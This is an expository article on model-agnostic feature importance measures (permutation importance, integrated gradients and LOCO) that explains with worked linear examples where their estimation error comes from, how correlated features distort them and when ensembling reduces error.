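# LOCO and other model-agnostic feature importance measures: where their estimation error comes from and when ensembling reduces it

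## What a feature importance number is meant to measure

Feature importance measures quantify how much each input of a predictive model, also called a feature, covariate or variable, contributes to predicting an outcome. Biomedical researchers use them to choose which genes or proteins to study further. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) used them in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* to examine how much a proprietary score of reoffending risk, of a kind that US courts consult, depends on race and sex.

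There are many such measures, and they can disagree about the same model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a data scientist who predicts daily bike rentals from 12 features, using 731 days of data. She trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it predicts well. She then ranks the features by two measures. Permutation importance (PFI) shuffles one feature's values and records how much the forest's error rises. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) refits the forest without the feature and records how much worse the new forest predicts. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the data began make the top six on both lists, but in different positions. The lists can differ without either being mistaken, because the two methods measure different things. Each measurement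 also has some error, because the data are finite and the forest is imperfect.

### Risk and the best possible predictor

A predictor is a function f that takes the features X and returns a guess f(X) at the outcome Y. A loss function scores each guess. The usual choice for numerical outcomes is squared loss, (Y − f(X))². The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on new data, which for squared loss is its mean squared error:

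R(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²]

The expectation runs over the whole population of cases that the data could have come from, so nobody observes the risk directly.

The oracle predictor is the predictor with the lowest possible risk given a set of features. With squared loss, it is the conditional mean, which is the average outcome among cases that share the same feature values. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) points out that the conditional mean is also optimal for several common measures of performance on yes/no outcomes. For classification accuracy, the oracle predicts "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above one half.

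A small example makes this concrete:

Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise

The two features are jointly normal with correlation r, and the noise is normal and independent of both. All three have mean 0 and variance 1. The average outcome given X₁ and X₂ is 2X₁ + X₂, so that is the oracle predictor. Its only error is the noise, which makes the oracle risk 1 for any r.

An analyst does not know the coefficients 2 and 1 and has to estimate them. Suppose the fitted model comes out as 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂. Its excess risk is its risk minus the risk of the oracle predictor on the same features. To find it, split the model's error into two pieces, writing f* for the oracle predictor:

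Y − f(X) = [Y − f*(X)] + [f*(X) − f(X)]

The first piece is noise that no function of the features can predict, so when one squares the sum and takes the average, the cross term vanishes. What remains is

R(f) − R(f*) = E[(f(X) − f*(X))²]

Under squared loss, the excess risk is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the oracle's. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, stress that this identity has no remainder term. For the fitted model above, the difference is −0.2X₁ + 0.1X₂, whose mean square is 0.05 − 0.04r. The excess risk is 0.05 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.03 when r is 0.5, because the two coefficient errors have opposite signs and partly cancel when the features are positively correlated. Excess risk can come from a type of model that cannot express the oracle, from too little training data, or from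 randomness in the fitting procedure.

### Estimating risk from data

Analysts fit a model on training data and evaluate it on separate test data, because a flexible model also fits chance patterns in its training data, so its loss there understates its risk. In one simulation, Ewald and colleagues trained on 70% of 10,000 observations and tested on the other 30%.

The average loss over n test points estimates the risk, with some error because the points are only a sample. This is the test-set error. In the running example, the oracle predictor has a true risk of 1. If it is tested on 200 points, the typical size of the test-set error (the standard error) is √(2/200), or 0.1. With 800 points it is 0.05, and with 20,000 it is 0.01. The standard error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times.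 Some errors shrink more slowly. An error that shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth root of n takes sixteen times the data to halve, and with enough data it will be larger than the test-set error.

Adding test points does not correct a flaw in the model. If r is 0 and the analyst tests 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂ to estimate the oracle risk, then as the test set grows, the average loss converges to 1.05 instead of the oracle risk.

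Bias and variance describe these two kinds of error. If a whole study were repeated many times with fresh data, the variance would measure how much the estimates spread around their average, and the bias would be the gap between that average and the true value. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. If, for simplicity, every repetition ended with the same fitted model as above, its average test loss would have a squared bias of 0.05², or 0.0025, as an estimate of the oracle risk. The variance would be about 0.01 with 200 test points, which is most of the error, but only about 0.0001 with 20,000, so nearly all the error would then be bias.

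### Helping prediction and being used by a model

The term "feature importance" refers to two different quantities. Population importance is how much a feature helps to predict the outcome in the population when it is used as well as possible. It is defined through oracle predictors, so it is a property of the data distribution. Fitted-model importance is how much a particular trained model relies on the feature, whether or not the model predicts well. Fisher and colleagues, who mostly study fitted-model importance, prefer to call it "model reliance" to distinguish it from population importance.

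An example from Ewald and colleagues shows that a model can rely on a feature whose population importance is zero. Let Y and X₁ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁. Neither feature carries any information about Y, so every population importance is zero. The model f(X) = X₁ − X₂ always predicts 0, which is the oracle prediction, so its risk is 1 and its excess risk is zero. When the values of X₁ are shuffled, the two terms no longer cancel and the risk rises to 3. By this measure, the model's reliance on X₁ is 2, although X₁ is useless for predicting Y.

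Something very like this contrived-looking example arose when the same researchers fitted an ordinary linear model with interaction terms to simulated data. Two of the five features, X₁ and X₂, were near-copies of each other and had nothing to do with the outcome. The fitted model explained more than 99% of the variance in the test data, but it still contained the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, so it depended on irrelevant features despite its high accuracy.

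Conversely, a valuable feature can look unimportant merely because one algorithm makes little use of it, as Williamson and colleagues point out. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The model cannot rely on body mass index, but its coefficients do not settle whether body mass index helps to predict mortality in people.

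Which question matters depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues contrast a bank's loan model with a search for genes that influence how a cancer responds to drugs. A rejected applicant wants to know what drove this model's decision, while a biologist cares much more about the genes than about the particular model. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the same attribution method. One gives credit only to features the model uses, and the other also spreads credit over correlated features. In the loan data, the first version better identified changes that would lower an applicant's predicted risk of default. In the gene data, the researchers had simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version recovered more of those 40.

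Applied papers often confuse the questions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines business research, describes how they present results about a model's predictions as findings about the outcome itself, usually without acknowledging the change.

The distinction also decides what counts as an error. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, split the distance between the truth and an estimate in two:

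population importance − estimate = (population importance − fitted-model importance) + (fitted-model importance − estimate)

The first bracket is called model error. It includes the error from using a model type that cannot capture the real relationship and the error from training on a limited sample. The second bracket is the test-set error, plus any numerical approximation. More test data will reduce only the second bracket.

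Zhao and Williamson simulated a yes/no outcome whose probability follows an S-shaped curve in two of 60 features. Each of the two had a population importance of 0.071. For a straight-line model, which has the wrong shape for such data, the fitted-model importance was 0.057. Over 200 simulated datasets, one estimator using that straight-line model averaged 0.059. The estimator therefore has almost no bias for how much the model relies on the feature, but it underestimates the feature's population importance by about a sixth. A reader cannot tell from the estimate alone which of the two quantities the analyst meant to measure.

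Someone who has settled on the population question still has to choose a definition of importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example. Let Y = ZW + noise, with Z and W independent, and let Q be a third feature that has correlation 0.6 with Z but no effect of its own on Y. All three features have variance 1. None of them reduces the risk when used alone. Adding W to the other two reduces it by 1, adding Z reduces it by 0.64, and adding Q does not reduce it. A definition that averages over all subsets of features assigns Q some importance, because Q can substitute for Z when Z is missing. LOCO is meant to measure the second of these values, the reduction in risk from adding a feature to all the others.

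Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, quote a remark by Hama, Mase and Owen that "there is no ground truth for variable importance". That seems right about the choice of definition, but once an analyst has chosen one, the population value is a definite number, and estimates of it can be more or less accurate. Verdinelli and Wasserman also distinguish causal importance, which concerns how an outcome would have changed had a person been, say, five years younger. Neither population importance nor fitted-model importance measures this without further assumptions.

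### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

A fitted-model importance score describes the model it was computed from, but the method that computes it is called "model-agnostic" if it can be applied to any model. Such a method needs only the model's predictions or the ability to refit it. Methods that use a neural network's gradients or a tree's splits do not qualify. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen needed a model-agnostic method to compare large pretrained models for tabular data with boosted trees and a linear method, and they excluded importance scores that exist only for trees.

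For population importance, "model-agnostic" describes the quantity being estimated. Williamson and colleagues define importance without reference to any algorithm, so two analysts with different software are trying to estimate the same value. Their estimates can still differ because they need algorithms to approximate the oracle predictors. LOCO is model-agnostic both in this sense and in the sense that it works with any learning algorithm, so the two are easy to confuse.

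### Ensembles

An ensemble, in the sense that matters here, is a predictor that averages the predictions of several models. With B members f₁ to f_B, its prediction is

f_ens(X) = (f₁(X) + … + f_B(X)) / B

For classification, the ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities. Averaging helps only if the members differ, and there are two standard ways to make them differ.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each model in the ensemble on a different resample of the data. For each model, the analyst draws n rows with replacement from the n training rows, so some rows appear several times and roughly a third do not appear at all. Seed averaging keeps the training data the same and varies the random seed, which determines a neural network's starting weights or the features that a tree considers at each split. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and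 colleagues, 2026) calls seed averaging "voting". Random forests combine resampled data with a random choice of features at each split.

In the running example, averaging reduces the error on X₁ but not the error on X₂. Take r = 0 and average the earlier model, 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂, with a second one, 2.1X₁ + 1.1X₂. Their excess risks are 0.05 and 0.02. The average, 1.95X₁ + 1.1X₂, has an excess risk of 0.0125, lower than either. The errors on X₁ have opposite signs and largely cancel. Both models overstate the coefficient of X₂ by 0.1, so the ensemble does too.

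The excess risk of a fitted model, averaged over repeated training, is the squared bias of its predictions plus their variance. Averaging several models reduces the variance to the extent that the models differ, but does not change the bias they share. Bagging reduces the variance that comes from the draw of the training data, and seed averaging reduces the variance that comes from randomness in the fitting procedure. Least-squares linear regression has no such randomness, so averaging fits from different seeds has no effect.

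## Permutation importance and gradient attribution, 2001 to 2022

Training a new model for every feature is slow when there are many features or each model takes hours to train. Permutation importance and integrated gradients avoid this retraining because they use a single trained model. Integrated gradients uses the slope of the model's output between a reference input and the actual one.

### Breiman's procedure

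Permutation importance dates from 2001, when Breiman, in *Random Forests*, used it to find out which inputs a forest depended on. The rows that bagging leaves out of a tree's resample, its "out-of-bag" rows, serve as test data for that tree. For a forest that predicts classes, the steps are:

1. Grow a tree and collect its out-of-bag rows.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among those rows, leaving the other features and the outcomes in place.
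3. Run the altered rows through the tree and save the predicted classes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every feature, and the whole sequence for every tree.
5. For each row and each shuffled feature, take the most common prediction among the trees that did not train on that row, and compare it with the true class.
6. Report the percentage by which this error rate exceeds the ordinary out-of-bag error rate.

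Breiman's forests had 1,000 trees and needed no separate test set. One of them predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16, so the feature with the high importance score was highly predictive.

In medical data on diabetes, variable 2 had by far the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 misclassified 29.7% of cases. Adding variable 8 lowered this only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two features are identical, a forest splits on each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, but adding one to a forest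 that already has the other does not reduce its error.

### The population version

The same idea works for any model and any loss. In a large data set, shuffling a feature amounts to drawing it afresh from its own distribution, independently of everything else. Write X̃ for an input in which feature j has been redrawn this way. The permutation importance of feature j for a model f is

PFI(f) = E[(Y − f(X̃))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²]

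Both terms use the same model f. The result is a fitted-model importance if f is a trained model and a population importance if f is the oracle predictor.

In the running example, the oracle predictor is 2X₁ + X₂. Replace X₁ by an independent draw X₁′. The error becomes

Y − 2X₁′ − X₂ = 2(X₁ − X₁′) + noise

X₁ and X₁′ are independent with variance 1, so their difference has variance 2. The mean squared error is therefore 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. Subtracting the oracle risk of 1 gives a permutation importance of 8 for X₁. The same calculation gives 2 for X₂. The correlation r between the features does not affect these values, because X₂ cancels before the error is squared.

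The value of 8 is larger than the increase in risk from not knowing X₁. If r is 0, an analyst without X₁ would do best to substitute its mean, which would raise the risk by only 4. Shuffling substitutes a wrong value instead, and the random variation this causes in the prediction adds another 4.

When r is 0, the permutation importance of X₁ for the fitted model 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂ is 7.2, which is 0.8 below the population value, even though the model's excess risk is only 0.05. The importance is 2 × 2 × 1.8, where 1.8 is the fitted coefficient, so a coefficient that is 10% too low makes the importance 10% too low. Because the importance is linear in the fitted coefficient, the importance for an ensemble of such models equals the average of its members' importances. In experiments by Paillard and colleagues with more flexible models, it also made little difference whether importance was computed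 for the ensemble or averaged over its members.

### Inputs unlike any in the data

If r is 0.9, X₁ and X₂ are usually close together. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, and they differ by more than 1.34 in only about one case in 370. Shuffling X₁ raises the standard deviation to 1.41, and the two then differ by more than 1.34 in about a third of cases.

The oracle predictor still gives the right answer for these strange inputs, but a fitted model had almost no training data near them, so its predictions there depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. An ordinary test set will not reveal this extrapolation problem, because it has almost no data there either.

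Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied the problem by simulation. In one design, two features with equal effects on the outcome were either independent or had a correlation of 0.9. The correlation raised the permutation importance of both features in flexible models. They also proved that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected permutation importance depends only on its coefficient and variance, as in the calculation above.

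Hooker and colleagues isolated the error better in another design, where the outcome was x₁ plus noise and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect of its own. The oracle predictor ignores x₂, so the population permutation importance of x₂ is zero and any estimate above zero is an error. They trained 100 random forests and 100 small neural networks on such data and examined the models' predictions at the shuffled points.

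The forests erred because each tree divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average training outcome within each one. A shuffled point with a high x₁ and a low x₂ has no training points near it, so its rectangle has to stretch to the diagonal band where the data lie. Trees whose rectangles reach the band at points with a similar x₁ predict fairly well, but trees whose rectangles reach it at points with a similar x₂, where x₁ is also low, predict far too low a value. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its output in the empty corners depends on x₂ as well as x₁, and shuffling x₂ raises the error.

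The neural networks had a different fault. Away from the training data, their predictions varied much more from one network to another, and this variation inflates the loss after shuffling.

Hooker and colleagues also computed four measures that avoid the empty regions. One, conditional importance (CFI), redraws the feature from its distribution given the other features. The other three train a new model after removing the feature, shuffling it, or conditionally redrawing it, respectively. Over 10 simulated data sets of 200 observations each, all four ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. They also gave the two correlated features less importance than when those features were independent.

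With real data, it is harder to tell what has gone wrong. Hooker and colleagues used a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by out-of-bag permutation importance, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. They warn that an analyst who relied on the permutation ranking might keep temperature and drop the year, which would harm later predictions. The warning is fair for someone choosing features, but the example does not show that extrapolation caused the disagreement, because even the oracle predictor would give a high permutation importance to a feature that a new model could easily replace with others. The simulation with a useless x₂ is stronger evidence because the correct importance of x₂ is known to be zero.

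In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also argue that methods that shuffle features freely are flawed because of extrapolation errors, and they propose three restricted alternatives.

### What a forest's importance converges to

A perfect model would not suffer from extrapolation, but its permutation importance could still be hard to interpret. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, examined this for random forests, where permutation importance goes by the name "mean decrease accuracy", or MDA. They found that popular software packages compute three different scores under that name:

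- The Python library scikit-learn shuffles the feature in a separate test set and records the rise in the whole forest's error.
- The package ranger shuffles the feature in each tree's out-of-bag rows, records the rise in that one tree's error, and averages over the trees. Bénard and colleagues credit this version to Breiman, although the procedure in his 2001 paper scores the trees' combined vote.
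- The package randomForestSRC offers a version that combines the trees' out-of-bag predictions and then records the rise in the error of the combined prediction.

Bénard and colleagues then proved what each score converges to as the data grow, for a forest whose predictions converge to the oracle's. The scikit-learn and ranger scores converge to the population permutation importance. This is a sum of three parts, none of which can be negative. For X₁ in the running example, they are:

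| Part of the permutation importance of X₁ | Formula | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal loss: explained variance lost when X₁ is unavailable | 4(1 − r²) | 4 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Redraw variance: variance of the prediction when X₁ is redrawn independently and X₂ is fixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shift: mean squared change in the average prediction at each value of X₂ | 4r² | 0 | 1 | 3.24 |
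| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The score that combines the trees' predictions before measuring the error converges to 4 here, because each tree has its own shuffle and averaging over many trees removes the redraw variance. Two analysts who use different packages on the same forest can therefore get different importances, and possibly different rankings if the features are correlated and interact, however much data they have.

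LOCO estimates the removal loss, which Bénard and colleagues consider the right quantity for finding a small set of features that predicts well. When r is 0.9, the removal loss makes up less than a tenth of the total permutation importance, so permutation importance is a poor guide to which features one can drop. Bénard and colleagues call MDA inconsistent because its scores converge to the wrong value for this purpose.

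The criticism is weaker when the goal is to find every influential feature, including near-duplicates. The oracle predictor in the running example is additive, meaning that each feature contributes its own separate term. For additive predictors, the total is always twice the variance of the feature's own term, whatever the correlations. Bénard and colleagues consider this quite relevant for ranking features.

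The interpretation fails when correlated features also interact. Suppose that Y = X₁X₂ + noise, with the same two features as before. As r rises from 0 to 0.9, the removal loss for X₁, 1 − r², falls from 1 to 0.19, while its permutation importance, 2 + 2r², rises from 2 to 3.62. The increase comes entirely from the shift, for which Bénard and colleagues could find no clear meaning.

The redraw variance is a sensible measure of importance. Verdinelli and Wasserman derive the same quantity by calculating what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the others, and then divide it by the feature's variance. For X₁ in the running example, this gives 4 at every r. The advantage is that an influential feature does not look irrelevant merely because another feature resembles it. However, estimating the measure requires predictions for combinations of features that are rare in the data, which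 can cause a large bias, and Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a variant of LOCO instead.

The convergence proof also makes the strong assumption that the features fill a whole cube, with a density that stays above some positive number everywhere, so that every shuffled input eventually has training data nearby. Without this assumption, even the population value can be ambiguous. If X₂ were an exact copy of X₁, then 2X₁ + X₂, 3X₁ and 3X₂ would all be oracle predictors, since they agree on every input that can occur. But the permutation importance of X₁ would be 8 for 2X₁ + X₂, 18 for 3X₁ and 0 for 3X₂.

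### Integrated gradients

Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the features, whereas permutation importance summarises a model's behaviour over many cases. For a neural network, an obvious starting point is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why the gradient at the input is not enough. If a function of one feature x rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, its gradient at x = 2 is zero. This would suggest that x is irrelevant, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

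Their solution, integrated gradients (IG), uses the slope along the whole way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For feature j, the attribution is

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_j] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the attribution is that average times the feature's change from baseline to input. In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

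In practice, a computer averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. A property called completeness provides a check, because the attributions must add up to the difference between the two outputs:

IG₁(x) + … + IG_d(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

where d is the number of features. If the computed attributions do not add up, the analyst should use more points.

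For the oracle predictor 2X₁ + X₂, the gradients with respect to X₁ and X₂ are 2 and 1 everywhere, so the attributions are 2(x₁ − x′₁) and x₂ − x′₂. If x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = −0.5, and the baseline for each feature is its mean, 0, then X₁ receives 3 and X₂ receives −0.5, which add up to the prediction of 2.5.

The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If it is 1 for both features, X₁ receives 1 and X₂ receives −1.5, so X₂ now has the attribution with the larger magnitude for the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, such as a black image for an object recognition network. Tabular data often has no such natural baseline, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to choose one as an open research question.

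The straight path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues defended it by arguing that their method was, in certain respects, the only one with a set of properties that an attribution method should have. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four new sets of conditions under which the method is unique within a class of attribution methods. These results help someone who already accepts the conditions, but they do not measure how close an attribution is to any fact about the data.

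Correlated features also cause problems for gradient attribution. The gradient with respect to X₁ measures how the model's output changes when X₁ changes and X₂ does not, and when r is close to 1 the data contain few such changes. If r is 0.99, the model 3X₁ has an excess risk of only 0.02 compared with 2X₁ + X₂, but its gradient for X₁ is 3 instead of 2 and its gradient for X₂ is 0 instead of 1. Networks that differ only in their random seed can also predict almost equally well but have different gradients.

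Integrated gradients is most useful for examining a particular model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

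### From one prediction to a global score

To compare integrated gradients with permutation importance, an analyst has to combine the attributions for many cases into one number per feature. A plain average does not work in the running example because, with the mean as baseline, the attribution to X₁ is 2X₁, which averages to zero. Averaging the absolute values gives about 1.6 for X₁ and 0.8 for X₂, a ratio of 2 to 1. Averaging the squares gives 4 and 1, the same ratio as permutation importance. The choice of average also affects how the score responds to ensembling. An ensemble's attribution for one prediction is exactly the average of its members' attributions, but this equality generally fails after taking absolute values or squares.

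None of these averages uses the outcome Y, so replacing the test outcomes with random numbers of the same variance would leave every integrated-gradients score unchanged. The same replacement would reduce the permutation importance of X₁ for the oracle predictor from 8 to 0 when r = 0.

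## LOCO: refitting the model without the feature, 2016 to 2025

Leave-one-covariate-out importance compares two models on real held-out cases, so neither model has to predict on the artificial inputs that shuffling creates. It requires an extra round of training for every feature. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues introduced the name and the procedure in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2017), first posted in 2016. They wanted a measure that would still have a clear meaning when the model is wrong, so they based it on prediction error instead of the model's coefficients.

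### The original procedure

To measure the importance of feature j with n observations:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Fit the full model f on the first half.
3. Delete feature j from the first half and run the same learning algorithm again. This gives the reduced model f₋ⱼ.
4. For each case in the second half, subtract the full model's absolute error from the reduced model's:

Δ = |Y − f₋ⱼ(X)| − |Y − f(X)|

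A positive Δ means that the full model came closer to the truth for that case. Lei and colleagues summarise the differences by their mean or their median. If s is their standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval for the mean is

average of Δ ± 1.96 × s / √(n/2)

With 200 observations, the second half has 100. If the differences average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 1, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor when a few errors are extreme.

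Tests for the median avoid that weakness. The sign test counts how many differences are positive. If the true median were zero or less, each difference would have at most a one-half probability of being positive, and the chance of 65 or more positives among 100 would be at most about 0.002. The test is exact at any sample size and assumes only that the differences have a continuous distribution. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the differences, but assumes their distribution is symmetric. Either test also gives a confidence interval, which contains every median the test would not reject.

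The median is more robust than the mean, but it also measures something different. If a gene variant greatly improves predictions for one patient in twenty and makes no difference for the rest, its mean importance can be clearly positive while its median importance is near zero.

Lei and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with 200 observations and 500 independent variables, of which only five affected the outcome. They fitted a lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero) to the first half of the data. It selected 17 variables, including all five relevant ones. They then refitted the lasso 17 times, leaving out a different selected variable each time, and computed Wilcoxon intervals for the median on the second half. They gave each interval a confidence level of about 99.4% so that they could be 90% confident that all 17 were correct. The intervals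 for the five relevant variables were well above zero, and the other 12 were close to zero.

This test was favourable because the true relationship was linear, as the lasso assumes, and the variables were independent, so none could substitute for another.

The same paper has a version that gives an interval for Δ at each observation. In a simulation with six features, one feature affected the outcome only where its value was negative, and its intervals were above zero where its effect was large.

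### What the interval covers

The interval for the mean covers E[Δ | first half], the expected difference between the two models fitted on the first half of the data. This target is a fitted-model importance, so a different random split would produce different models and a different target. Because the target is defined for the fitted models, Lei and colleagues need no assumptions about the learning algorithm. If the algorithm fits badly, the interval is still valid, but it describes the difference between two bad models.

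The documentation of an R package from mlr-org, a group that develops machine-learning software, gives an example in which the simulated outcome is 2x₁x₂ + x₃ plus noise with variance 0.25. Two further features are irrelevant, and all five are independent. A neural network trained on all five had a mean squared error of 1.64 on the test data, far above the oracle risk of 0.25. For each feature, the software then trained 30 networks without it and compared them with that one full network. The irrelevant features had average importances of −0.77 and −0.57, and the 30 values for one of them ranged from −1.32 to 0.82.

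The negative averages are accurate for these networks, because retraining without an irrelevant feature usually gave a better network. But the population importance of both features is zero. With three different splits of the data and a new full network for each, the two averages in the same documentation became 0.24 and 0.35.

### Guarantees for any selection method

Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2018), in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, kept the conditional target and strengthened the guarantee. They considered an analyst who selects at most k features from a large number and then fits a model to them. Their definition of the reduced model explicitly requires the analyst to repeat both the selection and the fitting, so the reduced model can include a substitute feature that the analyst did not select for the full model.

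Rinaldo and colleagues also changed the quantity slightly, by adding a small amount of random noise to each difference Δ and cutting off predictions beyond a fixed limit. Without the noise, the differences have almost no variance when a feature barely affects the predictions, and the normal approximation can fail. The noise makes the intervals slightly wider. With these changes, they could prove that the intervals for all selected features are jointly valid in large samples, for every distribution of bounded data and every selection method, even when an analyst selects features informally by looking at plots and discarding outliers. The same guarantee holds for intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases.

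For the median, they gave intervals that are valid at any sample size and need no added noise. The endpoints of each interval are two of the sorted differences. With 100 test cases and 17 selected features, joint 90% intervals run from the 33rd smallest difference to the 67th.

One of their simulations fitted linear models to data with 50 features and a partly nonlinear relationship. Nominal 95% intervals for LOCO covered their targets about 95% of the time even in small samples, while intervals for the regression coefficients did so only 80% to 90% of the time.

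However, selecting and fitting on half of the data can give a less accurate model. Rinaldo and colleagues call this a trade-off between inference and prediction.

### The population value

The population version of LOCO replaces the fitted models with oracle predictors and usually replaces absolute error with squared error. Let f* be the oracle predictor given all features, and g* the oracle predictor given X₋ⱼ, which stands for all features except j. The population LOCO importance then has three equal forms:

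R(g*) − R(f*) = E[(f*(X) − g*(X₋ⱼ))²] = E[Var(f*(X) | X₋ⱼ)]

The left expression is the rise in risk from losing the feature. The middle expression is the mean squared difference between the two oracle predictors. The right expression is the variance that remains in the full oracle's prediction once all the other features are known, averaged over their values. In sensitivity analysis, which studies how a computer model's inputs affect its output, this is the total Sobol index, often after division by the output's variance. Verdinelli and Wasserman also relate LOCO to R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. Dividing LOCO by the variance of Y gives the fall in R² when the feature is removed.

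The first equality applies the excess-risk identity for squared loss to g*, which is still a predictor even though it ignores feature j. The second equality holds because g*(X₋ⱼ) is the average of Y given X₋ⱼ, and therefore also the average of f*(X) given X₋ⱼ. Given X₋ⱼ, the mean squared distance of f*(X) from this average is the conditional variance of f*(X).

In the running example, Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, an analyst without X₁ can still guess it from X₂, because the average of X₁ given X₂ is rX₂. The best prediction is therefore (2r + 1)X₂, and the gap between the two oracles is

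2X₁ + X₂ − (2r + 1)X₂ = 2(X₁ − rX₂)

Its mean square, 4(1 − r²), is the LOCO importance of X₁. This equals the removal loss in the breakdown of permutation importance. It falls from 4 when r is 0 to 0.76 when r is 0.9. The same calculation for X₂ gives 1 − r², which falls from 1 to 0.19.

Conditional importance (CFI) redraws X₁ from its distribution given X₂, which raises the oracle predictor's risk by 8(1 − r²), twice the LOCO value. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that this factor of two holds for any oracle predictor under squared loss. It arises because the redrawn value varies as much around its conditional average as the original value does. This helps explain why Hooker and colleagues found that conditional importance and refitting without the feature ranked features in the same order.

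The three forms are equal for oracle predictors but not for fitted models. Suppose r is 0, the full model is 1.8X₁ + 1.1X₂ and the reduced model is 1.1X₂. Their risks are 1.05 and 5.01, so the risk difference is 3.96, close to the true value of 4. But the gap between the two models is 1.8X₁, whose mean square is only 3.24. Risk is lowest at the oracle, so small departures from the oracle barely change it, whereas the squared gap changes in proportion to the error in the coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, credit Williamson and colleagues with observing that the risk difference avoids a separate correction for this bias. Valid confidence intervals for the population value need further conditions on the fitted models' accuracy.

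### Correlation distortion

Wasserman, who had helped to introduce LOCO, later became one of its critics. He and Verdinelli object that the measure mixes two things. When the oracle predictor is linear and feature j has coefficient βⱼ, its LOCO importance is

βⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ])²]

The first factor measures how strongly the prediction depends on the feature, and the second is the part of the feature's variance that the remaining features cannot predict. As the features become more correlated, the product approaches zero, however large the coefficient is. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that a user could then wrongly conclude that the outcome does not depend on the feature. They call this "correlation distortion". The problem also affects studies of which patients benefit most from a treatment. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that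 two perfectly correlated variables both get zero importance even if they strongly predict the treatment's effect.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's 2021 paper used the name "correlation bias". The name is misleading because the population value itself is small. Even with unlimited data, the estimate for X₁ would be 0.76 when r is 0.9.

### Two corrections and their costs

Normalised LOCO divides a feature's LOCO importance by the part of that feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For a linear oracle predictor, the result is the feature's squared coefficient, so X₁ and X₂ have values of 4 and 1 at every r below 1.

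The division has several drawbacks. It requires another model that predicts the feature from the others. When the features are nearly collinear, the divisor is close to zero and magnifies any error. At r = 0.99 the divisor is about 0.02, so an error of 0.02 in the LOCO estimate changes the normalised value by about 1. The normalised value is also no longer a rise in risk, and ordinary random forests underestimated it in Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations.

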